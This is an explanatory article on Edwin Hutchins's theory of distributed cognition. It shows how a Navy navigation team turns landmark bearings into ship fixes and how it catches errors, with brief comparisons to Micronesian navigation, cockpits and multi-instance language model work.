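# Distributed cognition in navigation crews, cockpits and control rooms

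## What does it mean to say that a crew and its instruments think together?

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that seeks to explain how a group of people and their tools process information as one system, rather than how a single mind does. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it from the 1980s on, mostly by watching people at work, first on the bridges of US Navy ships and later in airliner cockpits. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) is the fullest statement of the approach, and its main case is a navigation team taking a large ship through San Diego harbour.

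Hutchins gives the ship, an amphibious helicopter carrier, the pseudonym *Palau*, and he also changes the sailors' names. Most of the time, one person can keep track of where such a ship is. Close to port, where it has little room to manoeuvre, a team takes over because the work may be more than any individual can do, according to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people that produces a new position about every three minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship reads the directions of landmarks through a telescopic sight. Someone on the bridge writes the numbers in a log, someone else draws lines on a chart, and another sailor measures the depth of the water. The sailors at the sights can't reach the chart, and the person drawing on it works from numbers that others have read. Even the navigator, who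 has long experience of the whole process, relies mainly on charts and logs that others have filled in. No one is aware of everything the team is doing at any moment, but the team still plots positions accurate enough to steer by.

### Moving the boundary

Hutchins began the Navy study treating thinking as something that individuals do under the influence of their culture, as he had in his earlier research on legal disputes in the Trobriand Islands and canoe navigation in Micronesia. He did not see how much of the thinking the team divided among its members until he had spent a first period on board. In a 1993 chapter, he described the team's results as joint accomplishments, "not attributable to any individual".

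Cognitive scientists explain what a person does by asking how the mind represents information and what processes transform, combine and pass on those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins asks the same questions about a whole cockpit, so the answers must include dials, printed cards and spoken figures as well as the pilots' memories.

One advantage of studying the larger unit is that an observer can see many of its representations. Psychologists can't see the representations in a person's head, so they have to infer them from careful tests. On the bridge of a ship, an observer can read the log, look over the plotter's shoulder at the chart and hear the sailors pass numbers to one another. What goes on in each sailor's head remains hidden, and Hutchins makes no special commitment about it, except that it forms part of the larger computation. This limits the book's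 account of how cognitive properties arise between people and their surroundings, which Hutchins later called "profoundly incomplete". He also acknowledged the complaint that the book has a great deal on the tools and very little on the people.

Hutchins also has a bolder reason for drawing the boundary around the crew. He holds that groups have cognitive properties that no one could predict from knowing the individual members, because those properties depend on how the group organises itself. He argues by analogy with the division of labour. Anthropologists already accept that social organisation affects how efficiently a group exploits its physical environment, and he writes that the same sort of thing "clearly" happens with thinking. The analogy is a good reason to look for such properties, but it doesn't justify "clearly", because only particular cases can establish them.

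Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, define the boundary of a cognitive system by function, so whatever takes part in the process belongs to the system, wherever it is. On this view, the work can spread across the members of a group, between a person's head and the objects within reach, and over time, since a crew using a chart relies on work that surveyors did long ago. The boundary may also move during the job as people and instruments start and stop taking part.

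Distributed cognition is therefore a way of looking at any thinking, not a special kind of thinking found only in teams. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, accepts that this means no experiment could prove or disprove it. Evidence can, however, support or refute specific hypotheses within it. Whether a crew literally thinks is a separate dispute, and much of the description holds either way. One of Hutchins's examples is the queue at a service counter. The customers could each try to remember who arrived before whom, but they don't need to if they stand in line, because their positions record the order. When someone leaves, that person drops out of the record too.

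### The vocabulary

A *representation* is anything that stands for something else in the task, as a spoken number on the bridge stands for the direction of a lighthouse. A *medium* is what holds the representation, such as speech, the paper of the log, the setting of a device or a sailor's memory.

Hutchins's account of computation depends on these two terms. He describes computation as the *propagation of representational state*, in which information moves from medium to medium and changes form at each step. The direction of the lighthouse becomes a reading on a scale, then a spoken number, then an entry in the log and finally a pencil line on the chart. The description covers people as well as instruments. If the sailor who keeps the log holds a number in mind for a second before writing it down, that sailor's memory is also one of the media. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in the same set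 of reviews as Keller and Bazerman, concluded that cognition "has nothing to do with minds nor with individuals". Hutchins claims less in his own analyses. He includes the two pilots' memories among the media of a cockpit, though he does not start from them.

A *cognitive artifact* is a made object that holds or transforms information for a task, such as a chart or a checklist. Hutchins's encyclopedia entry, *Cognitive Artifacts*, also includes a string around the finger and a shopping list. Following the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, Hutchins says that a shopper with a list uses different skills, writing and reading, to do a job that would otherwise require recall. The list doesn't improve the shopper's unaided memory, which may get worse from lack of practice.

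The people, skills and artifacts that come together to do one task make up a *functional system*. In the shopping example, these are the shopper, the ability to read and the list. The performance belongs to the combination, so testing the shopper's memory without the list, or examining the list without asking whether the shopper can read it, would reveal little about how the shopping gets done. The same is true of a sailor and a telescopic sight.

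### Three levels, and two ways of crossing an ocean

Hutchins borrowed a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, to describe what such a system computes. Marr held that a full account of any information-processing system has to cover what it computes (the computational level), what representation and procedure it uses (the representational or algorithmic level), and what physical form it takes (the implementational level). For example, the sum of two numbers is the same whoever works it out, but one person may write the numbers in decimal digits and carry from column to column, while another counts in tallies. Either procedure can run on paper, on beads or in an electronic circuit.

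At the computational level, navigation means combining constraints, which are facts that each narrow down where the vessel can be. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a UC San Diego reading guide for students, illustrates this with lines of position. One line places the ship somewhere along its length, and a second line that crosses it narrows the position to a single point. Hutchins argues that one computational description covers every known technical form of human navigation, and he tests this idea on a tradition very different from the Navy's.

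Navigators in Micronesia, in the western Pacific, sail hundreds of miles of open ocean without instruments and reliably find very small islands. In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins reports that they say they imagine the canoe is standing still once they are out of sight of land. In this picture, the islands ahead come towards the canoe, those off to the side slide by, and those astern fall further behind.

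| Marr's question | Navigation on a Navy ship | Traditional Micronesian navigation |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system compute? | Where the vessel is and how to reach its destination | The same |
| By what representation and procedure? | The ship moves across a chart on which the land is fixed; numbers and drawn lines give directions | The canoe stays still and the islands move past it, against a framework of stars |
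| In what physical form? | Sights, compasses, logs, charts and a team | A navigator's trained memory and senses, and the night sky |

The moving islands long puzzled European and American researchers, who kept trying to interpret the system through their own assumptions about ships and charts. Hutchins thinks that treating the canoe as still and the islands as moving makes the work easier, because the navigator has to relate the canoe, the islands and the stars, and a fixed canoe leaves less to keep track of. The stars serve as a compass with 32 points. *Navigation in the Western Carolines* (2011) describes how a student learns the points, then the point opposite each one, then which pairs of opposites lie at right angles to each other. With that knowledge, a navigator who has lost sight of the star dead ahead can steer by one directly to the side. Nobody made the night sky, so it is not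 strictly a cognitive artifact, but Hutchins points out that the navigator uses it much as a Navy navigator uses manufactured equipment.

The comparison with Micronesian navigation is less secure than the Navy material. In *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins says that he built his model mostly from other people's published accounts. He never sailed with the navigators, and he says he believes his account is adequate but cannot be sure. If it is right, finding one's way at sea does not by itself require charts, numbers or a team, and the harbour crew uses them because of a particular history of tools and habits and because it needs frequent and exact answers in a narrow channel.

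*Stepping Inside the Cognitive System* (2020), a page of extracts from Hutchins's book, claims that one can describe the basic computations of ship navigation at all three levels using only representations that an observer can see or hear. No one can do that for a single mind. The claim covers only the basic computations and leaves out how a sailor picks out the right landmark.

### How the observers worked

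Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. After most of a week below the waterline, he spent the last hours of the trip on the bridge, partly for the air. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but he was more interested in the navigation team. He began the project in earnest in the summer of 1984, when he was a civilian scientist at the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center in San Diego. He was free to study whatever he liked there, and the job helped him get aboard ships. He had also navigated racing yachts for years.

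Hutchins and the psychologist Colleen Seifert watched teams on several ships during real operations. They made long audio recordings on two of the ships and both audio and video recordings on a third. The conversations in *Cognition in the Wild* are transcripts of such recordings. In 1989 Hutchins turned to commercial aviation. Over about six years he observed more than 100 flights from the cockpits of old and new airliners, on domestic and transoceanic routes. He also drew on his own experience as a pilot and, with Tove Klausen, analysed recordings of an airline crew in a flight simulator. His best-known cockpit paper, on how crews remember speeds, gives what he calls a somewhat stylised account, based on an airline's operations manual. It does not quote at length from the flights he observed, because he thought that real transcripts would overwhelm readers who do not fly.

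This way of working is called cognitive ethnography. In ethnography, anthropologists spend long periods among people and record what they do. Cognitive ethnographers follow information through an event, from one person or object to the next. Hollan and colleagues describe the method as a collection of techniques, including interviews, participant observation and video. They insist that the researcher must know the trade, since an observer who cannot read a chart will not notice when a line on it is wrong.

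Close observation of this kind shows how a job gets done better than it explains why the job turns out as it does. A recording of a team that catches a mistake cannot show whether a team with a different layout would have missed it. Hollan and colleagues concede that the observations sometimes leave the conclusions open, and they propose settling them with experiments modelled on the natural setting. The sample is also narrow, covering a handful of ships from one navy and crews that follow detailed written procedures, so the findings may not apply to less structured work.

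People who build AI systems have a practical reason to read about these crews. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text, its *context window*, and the material for a large job may not fit. The job can be divided among several instances of the model, each a *bounded-context worker* with one part of the task and limited information about the whole. The sailor at the telescopic sight is in a similar position and, as Seifert and Hutchins observed, may treat a direction as no more than three digits to report. People further along use the log and the chart to turn those digits into a position. Hollan and colleagues call social organisation a form of cognitive architecture, since it largely determines how information flows through a group, and in 2000 they already counted AI researchers working on distributed problem solving among those interested in the question. The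 comparison is limited, because the sailor can overhear shipmates and expect to move on to harder jobs in the same team, whereas a model instance has its training and whatever text someone has put in its window.

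## How does a navigation team work out where the ship is?

A *fix* is a ship's position at a stated time. To get a fix near land, the *Palau*'s team measured the *bearings* of three landmarks. A bearing is a landmark's direction from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. Each bearing gives one line of position, and the ship should be where the lines cross. Hutchins calls the round of work that produces a fix the *fix cycle*. He described it in a 1990 chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, and more fully in chapters 3 and 4 of *Cognition in the Wild*.

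According to Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, about five people run the cycle itself. The sailors at the two sights are the *bearing takers*. The *recorder* keeps the time and the log, and the *plotter* works at the chart beside the recorder. The rest of the team measure the depth, steer or supervise.

### One bearing, from lighthouse to pencil line

Suppose a ship is entering harbour at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour) and the team wants its next fix at 10:15. The plotter has chosen a lighthouse, a water tower and the end of a pier, and the recorder has told the bearing takers over a phone circuit which of these landmarks to find.

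The bearing taker on the starboard side turns a telescopic sight, the *alidade*, towards the lighthouse. The alidade sits on a compass dial that repeats the reading of the ship's main gyrocompass. *How to Use the Telescopic Alidade*, a page of Navy training material, explains that the optics project an image of the compass card into the telescope, so the bearing taker sees the lighthouse and its bearing together. The recorder gives a warning and then, at 10:15, says "mark". At that moment the bearing taker reads 047 under the hairline and says "zero four seven" into the phone.

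The recorder writes 047 in the bearing log, with the time and the landmark, and repeats the bearing aloud for the plotter. The plotter takes a *hoey*, a protractor with a long transparent arm, and turns the arm to 47 degrees. The plotter then lays the hoey on the chart so that its base lines up with the chart's north and the arm passes through the symbol for the lighthouse. A pencil line along the arm is the line of position. It runs southwest from the lighthouse because the lighthouse is northeast of the ship.

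| Medium | Form of the information | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour | The direction from the ship to the lighthouse | Nobody yet | It changes as the ship moves |
| Alidade | A hairline over 047 on the compass card | Bearing taker | Until the ship or the sight moves |
| Memory | Three digits | Bearing taker | A few seconds |
| Phone circuit | The spoken words "zero four seven" | Everyone on the circuit | As long as the sound |
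| Bearing log | A written 047 with a time and a landmark | Recorder, and anyone who reads the log | After the cycle ends |
| Hoey | The angle between the arm and the base | Plotter | Until the plotter sets the next bearing |
| Chart | A pencil line through the ship's position | Plotter, and anyone at the chart table | Until someone erases it |

The plotter does the same with the tower and the pier. The three lines usually form a small triangle rather than meeting at one point, and the triangle also helps check the bearings.

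The direction has to become a number partway along because the crew passes it on by phone. Three digits take about a second to say, and the recorder can write them down. The hoey then turns the digits back into an angle for use on the chart. The log and the chart also keep information longer than the other media do. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short account of the same fieldwork, notes that each new reading replaces the last one on the sights and gauges, while the work as a whole aims at a permanent record on the chart.

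In a passage of the 1990 chapter that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins writes that each step "is a trivial task for the person who performs it", and that the steps in their proper order compute the ship's position. That is convincing for the middle of the chain, where people copy or repeat digits, but less so at the ends. Bazerman points out that the bearing taker has to match a name or description to an object in view. That may be hard on a crowded shoreline. If the sailor sights the wrong tower, the line will be wrong even if everyone after that does their job perfectly.

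### Why the moment of the mark matters

The three bearings have to give the ship's position at a single moment, and some go out of date faster than others. The bearing of a landmark dead ahead hardly changes as the ship moves, while the bearing of one directly to the side, or on the *beam*, changes fastest. At 10 knots a ship covers about 5.6 yards a second, so the bearing of an object 1,000 yards off on the beam changes by about a third of a degree every second. A sailor who reads it three seconds late will be about a degree out, even with perfect eyesight and a perfect instrument.

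One person taking all the bearings could allow for the ship's movement by reading the beam landmark at the mark and the others just afterwards. This is harder for a team, because two bearing takers can look at the same moment but must take turns speaking on a shared circuit. Each should read at the mark, remember the number and report it when the circuit is free. Hutchins discusses the team's failure to separate these two actions, which he calls shooting and reporting. If a sailor waits for a turn to speak before looking, the ship has already moved when the bearing is taken. An instruction such as "beam first" is clear to one person, but two people on a shared line also need to know whether it refers to the order of looking or the order of speaking. Hutchins concludes more generally that ideas which organise one person's actions often do not transfer easily to a group.

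### From this fix to the next

By the time the plotter has drawn the third line, the 10:15 fix is out of date. If the plotting took 40 seconds, the ship would have travelled about 225 yards since the mark. The officer directing the ship needs to know where it is going, so the plotter extends the track by *dead reckoning*, projecting a new position from a known one using course, speed and time.

Suppose the 10:12 and 10:15 fixes are 1,000 yards apart. The plotter sets a pair of dividers to that distance and marks it off from the 10:15 fix, ahead along the ship's course. If the ship keeps its course and speed, it should be at that mark at 10:18, so the plotter can project its position without working out its speed.

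The expected position also helps the plotter choose the next landmarks. They must be on the chart and visible from that position, and their directions should be well spread, because a bearing error moves the fix further when the lines of position cross at a narrow angle. A one-degree error in the bearing of a landmark 1,000 yards away shifts its line of position sideways by about 17 yards. If a second, correct line crosses it at a right angle, the crossing point moves by the same 17 yards. If the lines cross at only 20 degrees, it moves by 17 divided by the sine of 20 degrees, or about 50 yards. Two landmarks close together on the same shore can therefore give a poor fix even when the bearings are good.

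Once the plotter has chosen the next landmarks, the recorder passes their names to the bearing takers and the cycle starts again. Parts of the cycle overlap. The bearing takers can look for the landmarks while the plotter is still drawing, and the sailor at the fathometer, which measures water depth, works at the same time as both. Hutchins calls this overlap *pipelining*, a term borrowed from computer engineering, because one stage begins its next job before later stages have finished the previous one.

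### Finding the speed without arithmetic

Sometimes the navigator needs to calculate the ship's speed, for example when it has covered 1,500 yards in three minutes. Hutchins used this problem to show what tools do for the people who use them. AcaWiki's summary of his 1990 chapter, *The technology of team navigation*, lists the methods he compared: algebra on paper, a calculator, a nautical slide rule or nomogram, and the three-minute rule.

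If a ship travels 1,500 yards in three minutes, a navigator using algebra to find its speed has to remember that distance equals speed multiplied by time, rearrange the formula to give speed, and convert the units. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so 1,500 yards is about 0.75 of a nautical mile, and three minutes is 0.05 of an hour. Dividing 0.75 by 0.05 gives 15 knots. A calculator does the division, but the navigator still has to know what to divide by what, convert the units and press the keys in the right order.

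A *nomogram* is a printed diagram with one scale each for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the distance and the time and reads the speed where the edge crosses the third scale. This works because the logarithm of the speed is the logarithm of the distance minus the logarithm of the time, so a designer can space the scales so that lining up points replaces division. The designer also builds the unit conversion into the scales, so the navigator does no arithmetic.

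The three-minute rule gives the ship's speed without a special diagram. *Enaction, imagination, and insight* (Hutchins, 2007) describes how the navigator spans the distance between two fixes with the dividers, moves them to the chart's scale of yards and puts one point on zero. The other point falls on the 1,500-yard mark, and the navigator ignores the last two zeros to read 15 knots.

A ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour) is roughly the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so this rule gives an answer about 1.3 per cent too high. For a ship that covers 1,000 yards in three minutes, the rule gives 10 knots, while the actual speed is 9.87 knots.

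Bad timing causes a much larger error than that approximation. If the second fix comes 15 seconds late, a ship travelling at 10 knots will have covered nearly 1,100 yards, and the rule will give 11 knots. The rule works only if the team takes its fixes on time, so the recorder's clock is part of the calculation.

Like the shopping list, these tools don't change the user's own abilities. A navigator who uses the three-minute rule, for example, gets no better at division. In a passage that AcaWiki quotes, Hutchins writes that the tools move the problem into "a domain where the answer or the path to the solution is apparent". He says that nearly all ship navigators know the three-minute rule but few know why it works. It works because of the sizes of the units, and it gives the right answer whether or not the user understands it.

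The tools still require skill. In the 2007 paper, Hutchins criticises his own earlier analysis for leaving out the navigator's hands. The navigator has to open the dividers to exactly the right width and then carry them across the chart without changing it, so the tool must first move easily and then not move at all. An adjustable friction lock in the hinge makes this possible, but it takes practice. The navigator also has to know how to read the scale, because the same mark can mean a distance of 1,500 yards or a speed of 15 knots. The rule replaces a calculation with measuring and reading, which are easy for someone who has learned to do them. Comparing the steps gives good reason to think the task is different, but only timed trials could show how much faster or more reliable using the rule is.

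### Work done before the ship arrives

The chart changes a harder problem in the same way. Without it, finding the ship from bearings would be a problem in trigonometry. Let *x* and *y* be the ship's unknown distances east and north of some reference point, and let *a* and *b* be the lighthouse's known distances. The bearing of 047 then gives the equation

(*a* − *x*) cos 47° = (*b* − *y*) sin 47°

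A second landmark gives a second equation, and without a chart someone would have to solve the two together to find *x* and *y*. On a chart, each equation is a pencil line and the solution is the point where the lines cross. Surveyors found *a* and *b*, and mapmakers placed the lighthouse on the paper so that directions and distances on the chart match those in the harbour. The plotter uses their measurements every three minutes, though many of these people may have died long ago.

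Hutchins calls this *precomputation*, and he distinguishes between preparing a partial result, such as the position of the lighthouse, and preparing a means of computing, such as a flat surface on which drawing a line solves an equation. The compass rose, a circle of degrees that the mapmaker has printed on the chart and lined up with north, is also a means of computing. A navigator can carry a direction from the rose to a landmark with a parallel ruler, which keeps its angle as it moves across the paper. The hoey has its own scale of degrees, so the plotter doesn't have to carry the direction across the chart.

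The crew also prepares for each entry into port. Hutchins lists several of these preparations, including working out the ship's track into harbour, updating the chart, and posting graphs of the tides and currents. The crew also makes a table of *deviation*, the error that magnetism aboard the ship causes in its magnetic compass. This error depends on the ship's heading, so the crew measures it in advance and posts the results on a card beside the compass. The team rarely needs the card while the gyrocompass is working.

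These preparations stay valid for different lengths of time. A charted coastline may stay accurate for decades, a deviation table is good for as long as the magnetism around the compass stays the same, and a graph of the day's tides is useless a week later. Preparing them in advance leaves less work for the three-minute cycle, when the team has the least time to spare, but it also means the team relies on information it can't check during the cycle. If a buoy has moved since the last chart correction, the plotter may draw a neat line from the wrong place.

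Earlier decisions determined how the log's blank pages are laid out. According to a 1973 instruction, the U.S. Navy's *Navigation Workbook and Standard Bearing Book*, all its ships used the same bearing book, so a recorder who joined from another ship would already know where to write a bearing such as 047.

### One sailor or ten

In open water, one sailor on watch can do every job in the cycle. That person sights a landmark, remembers or notes the bearing, goes to the chart and draws the line. *The American Practical Navigator*, the US government's handbook of navigation, describes a similar arrangement on civilian ships, where the navigator must often take the bearings as well as plot them, and puts them straight onto the chart. A military team has a separate person to write them in a book. A lone navigator can remember the bearing and manage without a log, but a team has to pass it from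 one person to another.

A lone navigator also understands what each number is for and needs nobody else's cooperation to get it, but taking the bearings alone is slower. If 20 seconds pass between the first sighting and the last, a ship at 10 knots moves more than 100 yards, and the lines no longer refer to the same position. That makes little difference far from land but could matter a great deal in a narrow channel, where the navigator would also have to start again within three minutes while watching the depth and projecting the track. A team with two bearing takers can read the bearings almost simultaneously while carrying on with the other work.

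Dividing the work this way requires coordination, and Hutchins warns that two or more heads are not always better than one. He describes the team as a *production system*, a term from computing for a set of rules of the form "if this happens, do that". When the recorder says "mark", the bearing taker reads the scale and says the number, which the recorder writes down. The plotter can start on a line once the number is available. The work gets done in the right order without anyone directing every step, because each person's output prompts someone else to act.

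Each member of such a team needs to know and do only part of the work. The bearing taker has to recognise the landmark and read the scale at the right moment, but need not know where the ship is on the chart or how three lines give a position. The recorder does not have to see the landmark. The plotter needs its symbol and bearing, but could draw the line without having seen it. The sailor measuring the depth can ignore the bearings. None of them has to survey a coastline, and a navigator using the three-minute rule does not have to know why it works.

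Everyone on the navigation team must use the same names for the same landmarks, and the readings they combine must all be taken on the same "mark", the call that tells them when to take a reading.

Real crews know and do more than these minimum requirements. According to AcaWiki, Hutchins found that the actual division of labour looked very little like the official one, because people often helped with one another's tasks. He describes a recorder prompting the plotter and setting up the plotting tool for them. In his account, this flexibility keeps the information moving when something gets in the way. A team whose members knew only what their own jobs required could run the cycle when everything went well, but it would have little to fall back on when someone missed a cue.

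A second team, in the ship's combat information centre, plotted the ship's position by radar while the bridge team did its own work, according to a mariner who served on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. This team provided a comparison and could take over at once if the bridge team lost sight of the shore. The mariner, writing in a gCaptain forum thread about the 1990 chapter, said that the chapter clearly explains how crews worked on the bridge but leaves out the second team. Another participant replied that the book does mention the centre.

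### Satellites and electronic charts

Hutchins wrote in 2007 that crews had navigated with paper charts and hand tools "until recently". Crews now rely on satellite positioning for much of their navigation. It combines constraints, as the pencil lines do, but in three dimensions. The time a signal takes to arrive gives the receiver's distance from a satellite, which places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Signals from four satellites are enough to find the position and correct the receiver's clock.

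An electronic chart can then show the result without anyone reading a bearing aloud or setting a hoey. *Introduction To Marine Navigation*, a chapter from the 2019 edition of the government handbook, describes integrated systems that take data from the ship's sensors, plot its position automatically and send the signals that keep it on a chosen course. The navigator becomes a "system manager" who chooses the settings, interprets the output and watches how the ship responds. Another chapter, *Navigation Processes*, adds that crews have been shrinking as ships adopt this equipment, which leaves each member with more responsibility.

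In Hutchins's terms, automation has removed most of the media between the world and the chart, along with the people who connected them. The surveys behind the chart matter as much as before. The person on watch no longer has to draw lines quickly but must judge whether the position on the screen is right, with fewer intermediate steps to check. On a paper chart, anyone at the table can see when three position lines do not meet at a point.

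## How does the team catch its members' errors?

An oversized triangle on the chart is often the first sign that someone on the team has made a mistake. In a 1989 paper, followed by a longer journal article in 1992, Seifert and Hutchins reported "surprisingly high rates of error" in the ships' teams they studied, although all the teams worked satisfactorily. The finished fixes didn't show how common errors were, because the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them themselves.

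The 1989 paper gives no counts, so "high" and "virtually all" are the researchers' judgements, based on watching both lone navigators and full teams. They could judge only the mistakes they noticed. If a sailor read 046 instead of 047 and nobody objected, the recording would contain a plausible bearing and the researchers could miss the error. Every team also did its job well, so the researchers could not test their explanations against a team that failed.

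### What it takes to notice a mistake

Suppose a bearing taker reports a lighthouse at 047 and the recorder writes 074. Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for catching an error like this. Somebody else must have *access* to it, by hearing the bearing, seeing the log or seeing some later effect of the slip. That person also needs *knowledge* of how the work goes or what the result should be, since someone who doesn't know where the lighthouse is has no reason to doubt 074. The third condition is *attention*, because a plotter who is busy with the previous line may not notice the number. The fourth, *perspective*, affects which mistakes a person is likely to notice, because people in different jobs attend to different aspects of the same number.

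Access depends on what Hutchins calls the *horizon of observation*, the part of the others' work that a member can see or hear. The recorder and the plotter stand side by side and can watch each other. A bearing taker can hear the phone circuit but can't see the chart, and so might catch a misheard number but not a badly drawn line. Access also depends on the tools. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1990 chapter, Hutchins describes them as open, which makes it easier for team members to see one another's work and step in. Anyone at the chart table can watch a pencil line being drawn, but only the person holding a pocket calculator can see the sum on it.

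Many of the corrections came from people who were watching those around them. Each member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process they could contribute to, not only their own job. Members who can observe more of the others' work have more chances to catch errors, but they also face more distraction.

A heavy workload makes people tired or hurried, so they make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for catching other people's. Suppose a crew makes 20 mistakes an hour and misses one in 20, so one an hour gets through. If a difficult stretch of channel doubles both the number of mistakes and the share the crew misses, four an hour get through.

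### Promotion along the path of the data

New members of the team start with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and later move on to processing them. A bearing follows the same route within a few seconds, from the sight to the log to the chart, so the person who receives a number has usually done the job that produced it. A plotter who sees a line fall in an odd place may remember how easy it is to count the wrong way from a numbered mark on the scale and read 053 for 047.

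This arrangement gives one person both access and knowledge, which helps in noticing a mistake and working out its cause. Seifert and Hutchins say that it is not a necessary feature of such teams and that nobody seems to have planned it on these ships. A navy that trained its plotters separately could fill the same posts with people who had never taken a bearing. They would see the same bad lines but know less about what caused them. The ships' arrangement requires extra training, since the senior people have all learned jobs that they no longer do.

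The working areas on the bridge are also close together, so senior staff can oversee junior staff, advise them and take over from them, as *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes. This checking works mainly from senior to junior, because a bearing taker who has never plotted is in a poor position to check the plotter. Mistakes near the end of the chain therefore need someone more senior to catch them.

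### Digits and directions

The bearing takers missed many errors that they could have caught. Seifert and Hutchins compare them to meter readers, who report a number without thinking about what it means. They know what the plotter will do with a bearing, but their own job gives them little reason to picture it as a direction. Suppose a ship is heading north with a lighthouse ahead and to the right. A sailor who misreads 047 as 247 has reported a lighthouse behind the ship and to the left. He would see the mistake at once if he thought about the direction. It becomes obvious when the plotter turns the number back into a direction to draw the line.

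The compass display at the sights showed only part of the scale. The researchers suggest showing all 360 degrees, which would remind the sailor where each number points. But they note that a sailor who knows which readings are plausible may be influenced by that knowledge when reading the scale. A sailor who expects the lighthouse to be at 047, for example, might read 049 as 047. A sailor who thinks only of digits misses absurd readings, but gives the plotter a number that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where the ship should be.

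### What the triangle can reveal

A fix from two bearings can't reveal an error, because any two lines of position that aren't parallel will cross somewhere, even if a reading is wrong. A third line provides a check. Suppose three landmarks are each 2,000 yards away, on true bearings of 000, 060 and 120. If all three readings are right, the lines meet at the ship. If one reading is 3 degrees out, its line misses the ship by 2,000 × sin 3°, or about 105 yards. Burch's *Notes on Bearing Fix Accuracy* gives a rule for estimating this distance without a calculator. An error of 6 degrees moves the line by about a tenth of the distance to the landmark, so 3 degrees moves it by about a twentieth.

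The single point is now a triangle with sides of about 120 yards. The ship is at the corner where the two good lines cross, but the plotter can't tell from the triangle which corner that is. The position projected from the last fix, the depth of the water or a second look at the landmarks may help.

A small triangle is normal, because no one reads a compass perfectly. Its expected size depends on the distance to each landmark. Burch works through a real fix that an experienced navigator took from a motionless boat, using a hand-held compass that is usually good to about 1 degree. The three lighthouses were 1.5, 3.5 and 8.5 nautical miles away. An error of 1 degree would move their lines by about 60, 120 and 280 yards, so ordinary unsteadiness in the farthest bearing could move its line farther than a 3-degree blunder would move the nearest one. Even with these allowances, the boat's satellite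 position was only just within the expected range, and Burch concluded that the 1-degree estimate was probably optimistic.

### Three wrong bearings that agree

If the gyrocompass that supplies both sights reads 3 degrees too high, every bearing will be 3 degrees too large, however carefully the sailors work. What the plotter sees depends on where the landmarks are.

| Position of the landmarks | Bearings that are 3° out | What appears on the chart | Where the ship really is |
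|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 yards away, 60° apart | One | A triangle with sides of about 120 yards | At one corner |
| 2,000 yards away, 60° apart | All three | A triangle with sides of about 120 yards | Outside it, about 140 yards from its centre |
| 2,000 yards away, 120° apart | All three | A triangle with sides of about 360 yards | At its centre |
| On a circle of radius 2,000 yards that also passes through the ship | All three | A single point | About 209 yards from that point |

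Burch uses the two middle cases, with a larger error, to argue that landmarks should be about 120 degrees apart, because a constant error then cancels out at the centre of the triangle. With the narrower spread, one careless reading produces a triangle the same size as a faulty compass does. A plotter who assumes that one sailor misread a bearing might ask for it again, get the same number and still not know the cause.

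The last case is the most dangerous because there is no triangle. Suppose the true bearings are 315, 000 and 045, and the landmarks are about 2,830, 4,000 and 2,830 yards away. The landmarks and the ship then lie on a circle with a radius of 2,000 yards. The sailors report 318, 003 and 048, each 3 degrees too high. When the plotter draws the lines, they meet at a single point about 209 yards west of the ship.

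This happens because the error is the same in every bearing, so the angles between the landmarks don't change. The angle between two fixed points on a circle is the same from anywhere along the same arc of that circle. The reported bearings therefore fit another position on the arc as well as the true bearings fit the real one. An error of δ turns each line by δ about its landmark, which moves the point where the line meets the circle near the ship through an arc of 2δ, measured from the circle's centre. All three points move by the same amount in the same direction, so the lines still meet. The straight-line distance between the real and false positions is 2*R* sin δ, where *R* is the radius. With a radius of 2,000 yards and an error of 3 degrees, that is 4,000 × 0.0523, or about 209 yards.

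Navigators call this arrangement a "swinger" or "revolver". *Use of Sextant in Piloting* warns against it and notes that it can arise even when the ship and landmarks are only near the circle. The chapter recommends landmarks that surround the ship, or a middle landmark closer to the ship than the other two. This advice is for fixes that use the angles between landmarks, but both arrangements also keep the ship off the circle when the team uses compass bearings.

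A faulty gyrocompass is a *common-cause error*, a single mistake that affects several supposedly independent readings or checks, so that they agree but are all wrong. Three lines that meet are good evidence against a mistake in any one of them, but much weaker evidence against a mistake they share. A late "mark" is another example. If the recorder calls it 15 seconds late and both sailors take their bearings on the call, a ship at 10 knots has moved about 84 yards. The lines may still meet neatly, but not where the ship was at the logged time.

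Adding people helps only if they would miss different errors. If two checkers each miss one error in ten for unrelated reasons, one in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through. This applies to copies of one language model as much as to sailors. When the recorder repeats a bearing aloud, as pilots do with instructions, the bearing taker may catch a misheard number, but neither can tell from the repetition that the compass is wrong.

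Finding a common-cause error requires information from outside the shared source. The American Practical Navigator's *Piloting* recommends measuring gyro error with *ranges*, pairs of charted objects that line up when seen from the right place. If the chart gives the direction of the pair as 090 and the team measures 093 when they line up, the compass reads 3 degrees high and the team can subtract 3 degrees from every bearing. The team can also check its position against the radar plot from the combat information centre. Radar distances don't depend on the gyrocompass, so a position based on them should differ from the false one on the chart.

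### A navigator who does not navigate

Some ships had an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who did none of the computing but watched the others work and judged the result. Seifert and Hutchins think the evaluator pays some attention to how well the fix matches the physical world, which the team would not otherwise reliably do. An evaluator who looks up from the chart and sees a buoy on the wrong side of the ship has reason to doubt a fix even if its lines meet perfectly. Seifert and Hutchins see the same strategy in the roles of a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit.

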